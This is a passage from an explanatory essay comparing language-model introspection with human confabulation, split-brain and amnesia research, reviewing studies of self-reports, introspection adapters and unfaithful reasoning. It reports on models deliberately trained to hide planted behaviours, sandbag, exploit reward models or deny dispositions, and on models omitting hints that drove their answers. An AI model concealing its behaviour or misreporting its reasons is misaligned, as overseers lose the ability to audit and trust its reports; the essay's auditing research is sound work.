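Here wᵢ is the character's weight for attribute i, and oᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that decibels and gallons can go into the same sum. In one of the prompts, the spy Jason Bourne compares two central vacuum systems. The table shows the calculation for these systems, with invented weights and rescaled values (in brackets).

| Attribute | Weight | System A | System B | Points for A | Points for B |
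|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power | −40 | 597 air watts (0.2) | 926 air watts (0.8) | −8 | −32 |
| Noise | 70 | 68 decibels (0.6) | 65 decibels (0.5) | 42 | 35 |
| Dirt capacity | 10 | 5 gallons (0.7) | 3 gallons (0.3) | 7 | 3 |
| Hose reach | −80 | 45 feet (0.6) | 31 feet (0.2) | −48 | −16 |
| Filtration | 50 | 97% (0.8) | 95% (0.6) | 40 | 30 |
| Total | | | | 33 | 20 |

This Bourne buys system A. He likes noise, dislikes suction and strongly prefers a short hose, so a model that guessed his five weights from common sense would get the direction of three wrong.

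The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The examples contained the options and the choices but never the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character. The team estimated the weights the models had learned using logistic regression, which finds the weights that best account for a set of either-or choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

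In separate contexts, the models saw a pair of options and had to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without saying which option they would choose, so the contexts contained none of their own choices. The team averaged ten such reports for each character. It then fine-tuned the models again on correct reports for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights the fine-tuned models were using.

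| Model | Original model's reports | After training on choices | After training on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first column shows that the original models' reports were almost unrelated to the new weights. This rules out the possibility that the fine-tuned models had simply kept some of their ordinary preferences, which common sense could have predicted. Memorizing the answers cannot explain the last column either, because the weights were random and Macbeth's could not be used to predict Thor's.

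In a final experiment, the models chose for 100 new characters without any fine-tuning on those characters' preferences, so they had to rely on their own ideas about, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on reports about the original characters raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This test is closer to what an investigator would want, because most of a model's habits were not planted by a researcher. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the new preferences were ordinary ones and the experiment compared each model only with itself before the training. An outsider might have guessed the preferences just as well.

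Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting, since the models' choices and descriptions may just have had a common cause. The use of characters makes this easier to imagine. Just as a reader can work out from a novel what its hero likes, a model might learn from examples that Macbeth prefers low ceilings, then use that fact both to choose for him and to describe him. Even so, the models had learned something from examples alone and could state a good part of it, which Reber's participants mostly could not do with the rules of a grammar.

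### People asked the same question

People do surprisingly well on a similar task. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies, with nine attributes for each option, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported weights for each person. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for movies.

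These figures partly reflect how simply some people chose. About half of the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a nearly perfect score just by naming it. Without such participants, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for movies.

The study also included the observer control that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Other participants saw all of one person's choices and tried to work out the weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Their correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for movies than those of the people describing themselves, who had no bonus to earn. Observers who shared the person's age or background did no better than other observers, so shared assumptions about what such people like probably do not explain the difference. The result would have surprised most specialists, since the 147 decision scientists whom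 Morris and colleagues asked to predict the average correlation for homes guessed 0.44 on average.

Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models come close to the highest correlation found in people, about 0.80. However, the tasks were different. The people had just made the choices and could remember some of them, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. By Ericsson and Simon's account, those are good conditions for an accurate report. The models answered in a fresh context about preferences they had absorbed from examples, which is closer to implicit learning. The correlations were also calculated differently: Plunkett and colleagues pooled all the characters' weights instead of averaging over individuals.

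Morris and colleagues' work weakens one premise of the comparison between people and models, because it shows that people who deliberately weigh visible attributes know more about their choices than an observer does. Difficulty in explaining oneself is therefore not a general limit that models should be expected to share.

### One adapter for many models

Plunkett and colleagues trained each model to report on itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single adapter that can be attached to many models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct into hundreds of versions, most with one planted habit. One version mentioned tidal pools regardless of context. Others played down fire risks, always chose the cheapest home, or answered math questions correctly only when given a password.

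The introspection adapter had to make each of these models describe its own habit. The team adjusted it to minimize

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

where M is the original model, Δᵢ is the frozen adapter that gives model i its habit, and A is the introspection adapter, the only part that changes. The question x might ask whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and y is the true description. E is an average over models and questions. In a further stage, the team collected reports from models it had held back, had a judge model score them, and trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones.

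This design makes memorized answers much less useful. The questions are general and the adapter is the same for every model, so only Δᵢ determines which habit is the correct answer. Apart from lucky guesses, the adapter can be right about a model it was never trained with only by using the effect of that model's weights on its activations.

The hardest test used 56 models from a collection called AuditBench. Each had one of 14 worrying behaviors, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and had also been trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model using one tool at a time and made ten guesses about its behavior. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internal activations. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the self-reports, since the investigator could talk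 to the model and needed only one correct guess. But when asked a fixed set of direct questions with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their behavior at least once.

Larger models benefited more from the adapter. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions of new habits from familiar categories rose from 37.7% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, that share stayed below 10% at every size. A wider range of training habits also helped. With the 14-billion model, going from one category to seven raised the rate from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the same model's rate rose only from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories, and adding more categories did not help.

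With the adapter, models tended to describe what they did but not why. One test model had 52 habits that exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores replies during training. It reported 16 of them with the adapter, including one it had not been directly trained on, compared with two without the adapter. It never said that it was trying to get high scores, which was the aim behind all 52. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter on descriptions of single habits, which did little to prepare it to identify a common purpose.

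Another nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. A second model used the adapter's reports to list five likely behaviors. In 57.8% of cases, the list included a willingness to comply with harmful requests, but the reports never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not been trained to produce.

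All of these habits were added to the model on which the team had trained the adapter. To test whether an adapter could also find behaviors that were there before its training, the team started with a model that already had an AuditBench behavior and trained a new adapter on further habits, without training it to report the original behavior. The table compares the results with those from adding the same behavior after training the adapter. The figures cover two behaviors, neither of which the models ever mentioned without an adapter.

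| When the model acquired the behavior | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| After the adapter's training | 22% and 26% |
| Before the adapter's training | 8% and 10% |

The lower rates suggest that a contrast with the original model helps. But the adapter sometimes reported a behavior that had been present throughout its training, which an anomaly detector would have missed. This makes it a little more plausible that a model could report a habit it has always had, although a rate of 8% to 10% is weak evidence.

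### Information that is present but unsaid

Researchers can also look for unreported information by translating activations into text. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the language model frozen and trained only a small adapter that converts an activation pattern into a form the model can describe. The simplest version computes

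f(h) = αh + b

where h is the pattern, α is one number and b is a fixed list of numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, that comes to 4,097 trainable numbers. The adapter puts f(h) in place of a word in a prompt that asks for an explanation. When the patterns came from prompts about encyclopedia topics, the model's description matched the right topic best 79% of the time. A larger adapter reached 94%, while the model without a trained adapter managed only 1%.

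Pepper and colleagues also used the adapter to recover intermediate steps that appeared in neither the question nor the model's answer. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model might first identify Texas and then answer only "Austin".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose tool detected Claude's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested, also report that AI investigators using such translations outperformed other approaches at auditing a deliberately misaligned model. The investigators could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

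Like the injections that Qwen registered without reporting, a translation suggests that some of the gap between what a model has learned and what it reports comes from the last step, when the model describes its internal state. However, a translation is not what the model would have said if someone had asked it directly.

### What a trained report proves

When training makes a model's self-reports accurate, the reports may draw on information that was already available to the model when it wrote them. The training may also have built a connection that did not exist before, or taught the model which answers are usually right. More than one of these can happen at once, and we can't tell from a higher score alone which occurred.

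Shenoy and colleagues believe that their adapters mainly bring out an existing ability. Their best evidence comes from simpler versions of the adapter. Adding one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.38. The vector is the same for every model, so it cannot contain information about which habit a particular model has. It can only push a model towards describing a habit, and the details have to come from the model. A rank-1 adapter at one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Pepper and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model to describe its own features. The constant b accounted for about 85% of the improvement.

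The full adapter still did better than these simple ones, so training may also have built new connections. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for this from an experiment on the side effects of fine-tuning. The team collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published for their own purposes. They measured how fine-tuning had changed each model's willingness to help with harmful requests in 13 categories, and used the measurements as labels. Their adapters then had to make a model say whether it had become safer, riskier or neither.

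The team tried the usual kind of adapter and a new one that receives the original weights' output and the change from fine-tuning as separate inputs. It also trained simple classifiers to predict the answer from the model's activations. The table shows accuracy on versions of Qwen3-14B that the adapters and classifiers had not been trained on.

| Method | Familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
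| Asking the model, with no adapter | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 48.4% |
| Classifier reading activations | 66.4% | 45.0% |
| Usual adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% |
| Adapter with the change as a separate input | 72.6% | 56.3% |

The new adapter did better in unfamiliar categories, which suggests that a more direct route from a change to its description can help. When the team added the two inputs together instead of keeping them separate, the result on a stricter score fell from 32.5 to 17.5 out of 100. This score also counts the size of the change and gives rare answers equal weight.

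However, most of these accuracies are not far above what a constant answer achieves, and the classifier did about as well as the usual adapter. Since the classifier only detects a pattern in another system's activations, a correct "safer" or "riskier" from an adapter does not show that the model has special access to itself. Yoshida and colleagues accept this and see the advantage of adapters in the written accounts they produce, which a classifier cannot give. The models' accounts of how they had changed were much better with adapters than without them.

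Adapters also learn to guess. Shenoy and colleagues found that models with their adapters often report behaviors from the adapter's training set that they do not have, especially when the adapter is attached to the original model. With the adapter, two models that deliberately perform below their ability reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, but models without this habit also reported it in 15.8%. The two underperforming models never identified the circumstances in which they underperformed.

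The mix of training examples also affects these guesses. When the team included 100 models with harmless habits in training, such as acting as a safety-conscious medical expert, correct reports on one set of AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. The test models had not changed, so the drop must come from what the adapter had learned to say. The team suspects that it had learned to favor harmless answers. A person given feedback on their heartbeat count could be misled in the same way if their heart rate later changed.

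The false-alarm rate matters as much as the success rate. If an adapter produces reports of a behavior just as often in models that lack it as in models that have it, those reports are not evidence that a model has the behavior. Plunkett and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using random weights, because there is no usual answer to learn. Training might still have helped their models by teaching them that odd or negative weights are acceptable answers. But the models' reports about ordinary preferences also improved, so that cannot be the whole explanation.

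### When training changes the answer

An answer key stays correct only if the model keeps behaving as it did when the researchers wrote the key. Plunkett and colleagues used the weights they had meant to install as the answers, although the models' actual choices differed somewhat from these. They did this on purpose, because the differences probably came from common sense and they did not want the models to improve merely by learning to report common-sense leanings.

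The problem is worse when the answer key is a record of the model's natural behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on such records. They showed each model a few yes-or-no questions of a particular kind and asked how many of 100 similar questions it would answer "yes", taking the right answer from its own earlier responses. For the test, they measured a model's bias towards saying "yes", which is how much more often it affirmed a behavior when doing so meant answering "yes" rather than "no". This bias varies a good deal between models, so knowing how other models behave is not much help.

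The training improved the models' predictions even on categories of questions they had not trained on. The correlation between prediction and behavior rose from −0.17 to about 0.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.76 to about 0.95 for Gemma-4-31B. But the training also changed the models' behavior. Gemma's bias shifted by 0.05 on average and Llama-3.3-70B's by 0.27. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama's predictions partly reflected its behavior before training. It is unclear how far this is true, because the paper's text and table disagree about whether the predictions correlated at 0.93 with the old behavior and 0.74 with the new, or the reverse.

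Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.22. Predictions based only on how other models behaved also improved, by 0.13, because Llama's behavior had become more typical. More than half of its apparent gain in self-knowledge can therefore be explained without self-knowledge.

Guo and colleagues' work on introspective coupling suggests that a model's reports can track changes in its behavior, at least when training limits the change. But those reports were about particular answers, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies across many questions.

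In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict features of their next reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its descriptions of its general tendencies hardly improved, with an average correlation of 0.18 before training and 0.19 after. Three other models showed much the same pattern. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that the next reply is already represented in the activations when the model answers, so training only has to connect it to the report. Under this hypothesis, no single forward pass represents a general tendency, so training can only teach the model to associate a kind of question with a number. They did not look inside the models to test this.

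If the hypothesis means that models can report general tendencies only from memory, it is hard to reconcile with the other experiments. Plunkett and colleagues' models improved on characters whose weights they had not seen, and Shenoy and colleagues' adapter named habits of models it had not been trained on. The training setup may explain the difference. Blandfort and Pawar trained each model on the record of one model, so it could do well by associating questions with numbers. An adapter that must work on hundreds of models gets the same questions with different right answers, so it has to use something in each model that distinguishes it from the others. The habits in those experiments were also stronger and simpler than a natural tendency to say "yes". Yoshida and colleagues combined many models with unplanned changes, and their modest results suggest that both the training and the kind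 of disposition matter.

### Training a denial

An introspection adapter can be trained on a false description y, because the training formula makes whatever description the researcher supplies more likely. It would work just as well with "I have no unusual habits", so developers can train a model to deny a disposition that it still has.

The AuditBench models, for example, were first given a behavior and then trained, by two different methods, not to admit it. Two of these models never mentioned their behaviors under direct questioning, even when investigators tried hard to get them to. One gave uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The other wrote programs that only appeared to solve impossible problems. The model that exploited reward models was also trained to conceal what it was doing, and it admitted two of its 52 habits.

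This dissociation differs from the one in Reber's experiments, where participants may have been unable to put what they had learned into words. These models could produce a correct description once they had an adapter, so at least some of the relevant information remained after they were trained to deny it. A psychologist who saw only the denials might have concluded that the knowledge was implicit.

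Ordinary training can have a similar effect even when no one intends to hide a behavior. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models would misuse dangerous tools. The models kept predicting a misuse rate of zero for themselves, and most still did after training on records of their own behavior. Their answers about AI agents in general varied with the situation, so they had relevant information that they did not use when predicting their own behavior.

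## Does a model have anything like a speaking hemisphere and a silent one?

The models that learned to deny a habit still had information about it, which an adapter could bring out. In the most famous human cases of false explanation, the part of the brain that controlled speech lacked the information because surgeons had cut the fibers that would have carried it. These cases led to the prediction that a speaker without access to the cause of an action will invent one. Whether this applies to a language model depends partly on whether the model has anything like that cut.

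### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibers joining the two halves of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy when other treatments have failed. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field and controls the fingers of the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. If a picture flashes to the left of where a patient is looking, only the right hemisphere receives it, and after the operation that hemisphere can't pass the information to the left one by the usual route.

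Michael Gazzaniga, one of the first researchers to test these patients, describes the results in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). Patients could describe a picture shown on the right. When the same picture appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, yet they could easily point to an object like it.

Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux then asked how such a patient would explain an action that began in the right hemisphere. They showed one patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene, and had him choose matching pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken, to go with the claw, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, to go with the snow. When they asked him why he had chosen the shovel, his reply began "Oh, that's simple," according to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*. He explained that the claw goes with the chicken,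 and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

He could see the shovel and his own hand pointing to it, so he knew what he had done. His left hemisphere had no record of the snow, and the reason he gave fitted what that hemisphere had seen. *A little history goes a long way* describes a similar case, a patient who could read with his right hemisphere. When researchers flashed the words "stand up" to that hemisphere, he stood, and when they asked why, he said he needed to stretch.

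### The interpreter and its critics

Gazzaniga and LeDoux called this talent for explanation the interpreter. They proposed that a mechanism in the left hemisphere constantly searches for reasons for events, including the person's own actions. In Gazzaniga's account, it operates in everyone, and surgery only makes its mistakes easy to notice.

Some of the evidence comes from a guessing game. A light appears at the top of a screen on 80% of trials and at the bottom on the rest, in random order. People try to work out the sequence, and typically end up guessing "top" about 80% of the time. That makes them right on

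0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

or 68% of trials, when they could score 80% by always guessing "top". The right hemisphere of a split-brain patient does always choose "top", as rats tend to do. The left hemisphere looks for a pattern, and the patient always has a theory to justify it.

Later researchers have disputed how completely the operation divides a person. In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients and confirmed that neither could compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But the patients could report that something had appeared on either side, and where, using either hand or speech. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides perception but not consciousness. Pinto, Villa and colleagues defended a similar view in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) after testing one patient.

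Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the hemispheres may be cueing each other through behavior. For example, a small eye movement could show one hemisphere where the other has seen something. Gazzaniga had once made a related mistake. A patient saw "bow" with one hemisphere and "arrow" with the other, and drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. But when he was shown "sky" and "scraper" in the same way, he drew a sky over a scraper. Each hemisphere had drawn its own word in turn, and the words were combined only on paper.

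De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), who come from both camps, agree in their joint review *Split-Brain* that perception is largely divided and that control of responses can remain unified. They suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they could not identify or name what they saw. They also agree that the evidence cannot settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two.

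The newest study supports the classic picture. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. One of them, TJ, could locate a touch with the same hand on all 26 trials, but with the other hand on only 4 of 30. When she had an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing. When her right hand could not arrange colored blocks into a pattern, she said something was wrong with her vision, but her left hand then quickly completed most of the patterns. The team treats her remark about her vision as an anecdote. The study will probably not end the dispute, because these were short bedside tests, some with only a few trials, and Gazzaniga is one of the authors.

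A fourth patient, BT, still had about one centimeter of his corpus callosum, at the back. The researchers expected him to fail everything except the visual tests, but he passed every test. They first tested him almost six years after surgery, and they suspect his brain had learned by then to send other kinds of information through the remaining fibers. Some earlier patients with a similar remnant had shown partial disconnection when researchers tested them within months of surgery.

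The chicken-claw case requires only that the content of the snow scene did not reach the hemisphere that controls speech, however many minds the patient has. A patient might well be able to say that something had appeared on the left without being able to say what it was.

### What would the cut be in a model?

The inference from the patient has three parts:

1. The right hemisphere chose the shovel because of the snow.
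2. The left hemisphere controlled speech and had no information about the snow, because surgeons had cut the connection.
3. The patient gave a reason anyway.

The cut explains why the true reason was missing. Gazzaniga also needs the interpreter, which he believes everyone has, to explain why the patient gave a different reason instead of admitting that he didn't know. The case is evidence that a cut can lead to confabulation, but we can't infer a cut from confabulation, because something else may have kept the true reason out of the answer.

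The language models discussed here are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running set of activations for each word or word fragment. In outline,

h(l + 1, t) = h(l, t) + F(h(l, 1), …, h(l, t))

where h(l, t) stands for the activations at word t after layer l, and F is whatever the next layer computes. The first term carries forward what earlier layers have produced for the current word, unless a later layer cancels it. The second lets the next layer draw on the activations for every earlier word as well. Nothing in this design divides the network into a part that chooses and a part that explains. If the model explains a choice after making it, the activations from the choice are still available to it, and so are the words.

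The design does have a bottleneck. A layer can use the output of earlier layers but not of later ones. If a 64-layer network settles a choice in layer 60, only the last four layers can use that result directly at the next word. The first 60 receive it only through the word the model wrote. The network then has to combine information on the page, as the patient did with the bow and arrow. BT's single centimeter of connection suggests that a narrow connection can be enough, although it may need time or training before it is much use. A connection can also go unused. In experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, evidence of an injected concept reached the network's late layers but mostly faded before the answer.

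### Specialized parts that stay connected

Even without a surgical cut, a model might have one part for language and others for reasoning, and the language part might be making up the explanations. The intact human brain has a division of this kind. In *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension*, the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko describes an experiment that first identified the brain regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. With one exception, those regions did not respond to arithmetic, memory tasks or tasks in which people must suppress a habitual response. These tasks activated a separate network, part of which is close to the language regions.

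Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, cite a study of patients with brain damage who had lost most of their grammar but could still do arithmetic with nested operations. They also note some evidence that language and arithmetic interact, since reading a sentence with a certain structure can affect how people process an arithmetic expression with a similar structure.

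In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) looked for a counterpart to the brain's language network in 18 language models. Using a method from neuroscience, they picked out the units that were more active for real sentences than for random lists of words (EPFL, 2025). Switching off the most selective 1% of units badly impaired the models' writing. One Mistral model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but finished the phrase correctly when the researchers switched off randomly chosen units instead. The team found specialized units for reasoning or social understanding in only a few of the models.

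In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle object to this experiment. Models contain a few outlier units that can damage everything a model does when switched off. If the search for language units picked out these outliers, the garbled text would be weak evidence about language, and switching off random units would rarely reveal the problem.

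Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, have stronger evidence. They gave six large models 46 kinds of task, each made of paired problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored every unit with

a = (z₁ − z₂) × g

where z₁ and z₂ are the unit's activations on the two problems, and g is how strongly a change in that unit would shift the model's preference between the two answers. A unit scores highly only if it responds differently to the two problems and the answer depends on it. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their highest-scoring units on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%.

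The team then replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of units for one task with those from the other problem in the pair, and measured the effect on the remaining tasks. Interfering with language units lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Damage to general ability would have lowered both. Models with disrupted language units mostly still reasoned correctly but made grammatical mistakes. Models with disrupted physical reasoning units reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

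The disrupted models got the physics wrong and then reported their wrong conclusions. Their fluent but false sentences may sound like the patient's story about the chicken shed, but his right hemisphere had correctly matched the shovel to the snow, and he could not report why.

Specialized parts can also communicate well with each other. Every task in the experiment required an answer in words, so the reasoning units' results had to reach the output. Of the four kinds of units, only language units appeared in the early layers, which is consistent with the network first working out what a sentence means and then reasoning about it. Similarly, people with intact brains can say the answer to a sum they worked out mostly outside their language regions.

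One part of a model may pass a result to another without passing on the method that produced it. Kisako and colleagues found that five models used different circuits for the same expression, such as 2 * 1 + 3, depending on whether they had to spell it out in words or calculate it. If explaining a calculation also relies on different circuits from doing it, that might help account for Claude's false claim to have carried the 1. Claude could give the correct answer, 95, even if no information about the method reached the output. This is speculation, since neither study of specialization asked models to explain themselves.

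### Hints that models use and leave out

People with intact brains also confabulate. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied that an item's position had affected their choice, even though it had. Models allow a cleaner test of whether confabulation persists when the speaker has full access to the cause, because a researcher can put the cause in the context, where the model can read it while it writes its explanation.

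The usual method starts with a multiple-choice question that the model has already answered. The researcher asks it again with a hint that favors a different option. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for instance, C. If the model now switches to C, the hint probably had an influence, although a few answers may change by chance. The researcher then checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint:

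disclosure rate = switches that mention the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hints they had used. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports disclosure rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint, even though the hints had apparently decided the answers and were still in the model's context.

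*Why Models Know But Don't Say* also cites a keyword count in which openly available reasoning models acknowledged the hint 87.5% of the time in their working but only 28.6% of the time in their answers to the user. When a model wrote its answer, the context usually contained its own notes about the hint as well as the hint itself, so lack of information cannot explain why most of the answers left it out. Training in what an answer should look like is a more likely cause, because people who justify an answer normally argue for it on its merits and do not say that someone told them.

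Leaving out a hint is a milder failure than inventing a reason. A short answer leaves out many things, and a model that switches to C and then argues for C may be relying on both the hint and the argument. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* maintains that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that counting how often models mention hints can mislead, since a model may also mention a hint that had no effect on it. A model most resembles the patient when it presents an argument as the whole reason for an answer it would not have given without the hint.

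Disclosure also varies between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that an earlier study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though that study tested only one type of hint. Newer models have surpassed the ones in these experiments and may disclose hints at quite different rates. This does not affect the argument about the cut, because even one model that uses a hint in its context and gives a different reason is confabulating with the connection intact.

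### A word put in the model's mouth

The closest thing to a split-brain test for a model asks it to account for something it did not do. With some models, users can write the start of a reply themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey had Claude read a sentence and say what word came to mind. He then used this feature to replace its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude usually said that it was an accident.

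Lindsey then repeated the test, this time using concept injection to add the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 now tended to accept the word as its own, and in the examples shown it made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. It stated one explanation confidently, but seemed to notice that another was bizarre and backed away from it.

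When Lindsey injected the same pattern after the forced word, while the model was reading the question, there was no similar effect. The concept had to be present before the word appeared, so the injection did not simply make the model favor anything to do with bread. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network. The layer that was best for detecting injected concepts did not work here, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other Claude models showed a smaller one.

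Before each word appears, a network has already computed which words are likely to come next. Lindsey proposes that a later part of the network could compare the word that appeared with that prediction and treat a mismatch as a sign that the word came from somewhere else. This check would be useful for a model whose users sometimes write its replies for it, and it would not require the model to have any general ability to examine its own thoughts.

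The table compares the patient with the model.

| | Split-brain patient | Model with a forced word | Model with a forced word and an earlier injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produced the act | The right hemisphere | The researcher | The researcher |
| What the speaker could draw on | The claw, and the sight of the left hand's choice | The model's own earlier activations | Earlier activations that now contained the word |
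| Typical response | Accepts the act and explains it | Calls it an accident | More often accepts it, sometimes with an invented reason |

The model resembles the patient in the last column, where it takes responsibility for something that started elsewhere and gives a plausible reason for it. Without the injection, the model usually reported, correctly, that it had no part in choosing "bread", whereas the patient explained the shovel as his own choice even though his left hemisphere had no part in choosing it.

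The false explanations also have different causes. The patient was missing information, while the model used information from its earlier activations that the researcher had altered. If the model had been cut off from those activations, changing them could not have changed its answer. Lindsey's experiment is therefore evidence that a model's later account of what it was about to say draws on its earlier activations, at least over two turns of a conversation.

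The model's answer after the injection isn't completely wrong, either. The concept of bread was active before the word appeared, so "I meant to say it" has some basis. But the model invented the reason, since the concept was active only because a researcher had put it there. Similarly, the patient really had chosen the shovel and was wrong only about why.

Confabulation can therefore happen without an anatomical division, whenever a speaker readily gives reasons but the answer omits the real cause. Surgery can lead to that omission, but so can inattention, a habit of arguing on the merits, or an altered record of what came before. A model's false account of itself is not evidence that it has anything like a silent hemisphere.

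A failure that no change of question could fix would be stronger evidence of a division. Rewording the question would not have helped the patient's left hemisphere name the snow scene. But changing the prompt does reduce some of the models' failures. For example, adding a short document to the prompt made Qwen far more likely to report an injection.

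## What does a model have in place of separate memory systems?

People with severe amnesia also cannot report some events, however they are asked, because the memories never formed. Yet they still learn skills and habits from those events, which is the main evidence that human memory consists of separate systems. A language model holds information in two places, its weights and its context. These resemble the human systems, but they divide information differently.

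### Learning from forgotten examples

Larry Squire and Adam Dede describe the standard division of human memory into declarative and nondeclarative systems in *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (2015). Declarative memory holds facts and events that a person can bring to mind. It depends on the hippocampus, deep in the brain's temporal lobes, and on the areas around it. Nondeclarative memory covers other kinds of learning, such as habits, skills and simple conditioning, which depend on structures such as the striatum and the cerebellum. Psychologists also divide declarative memory into episodic memory, such as remembering a particular geography lesson, and semantic memory, such as knowing that Paris is the capital of France.

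The best-known amnesic patient, H.M., lost much of his hippocampus in an operation. In *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory*, Curtis (2017) recounts that H.M. gradually got better at tracing a figure he could see only in a mirror, although he could not remember the practice sessions.

Barbara Knowlton, Seth Ramus and Squire tested this with Reber's letter strings in *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* (1992). They had 13 amnesic patients and 14 controls without amnesia study strings from an artificial grammar. The patients were as good as the controls at judging whether new strings followed the grammar, but worse at recognizing the strings they had studied. They also did worse than the controls when the researchers told both groups to judge new strings by comparing them with the studied ones.

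*Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information* (Knowlton and Squire, 1996) is a follow-up study with 11 patients and 18 controls. The patients had a large memory loss, but their judgments differed little from those of the controls. On a separate memory test, controls recalled 7.4 of the 21 parts of a short passage immediately and 5.3 after a delay, while patients recalled 5.0 immediately and none after the delay. In the grammar experiment, everyone saw 23 strings for three seconds each, wrote each one down from memory, and then went through the set again. Five minutes later, they were told that the strings had followed rules and used "gut feeling" to judge 32 new ones, half of which followed the rules.

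| Judgment | Controls | Amnesic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a string that followed the rules | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Accepted a string that broke the rules | 41.5% | 43.8% |
| Correct overall | 61% | 59% |

Knowlton and Squire had also balanced the test so that the letter pairs and triples in both kinds of string had been about equally common in training. In both groups, whether a string followed the rules still affected judgments, and the familiarity of its pairs and triples had a separate effect. But in a further experiment, the patients had poor memory for the pairs and triples themselves.

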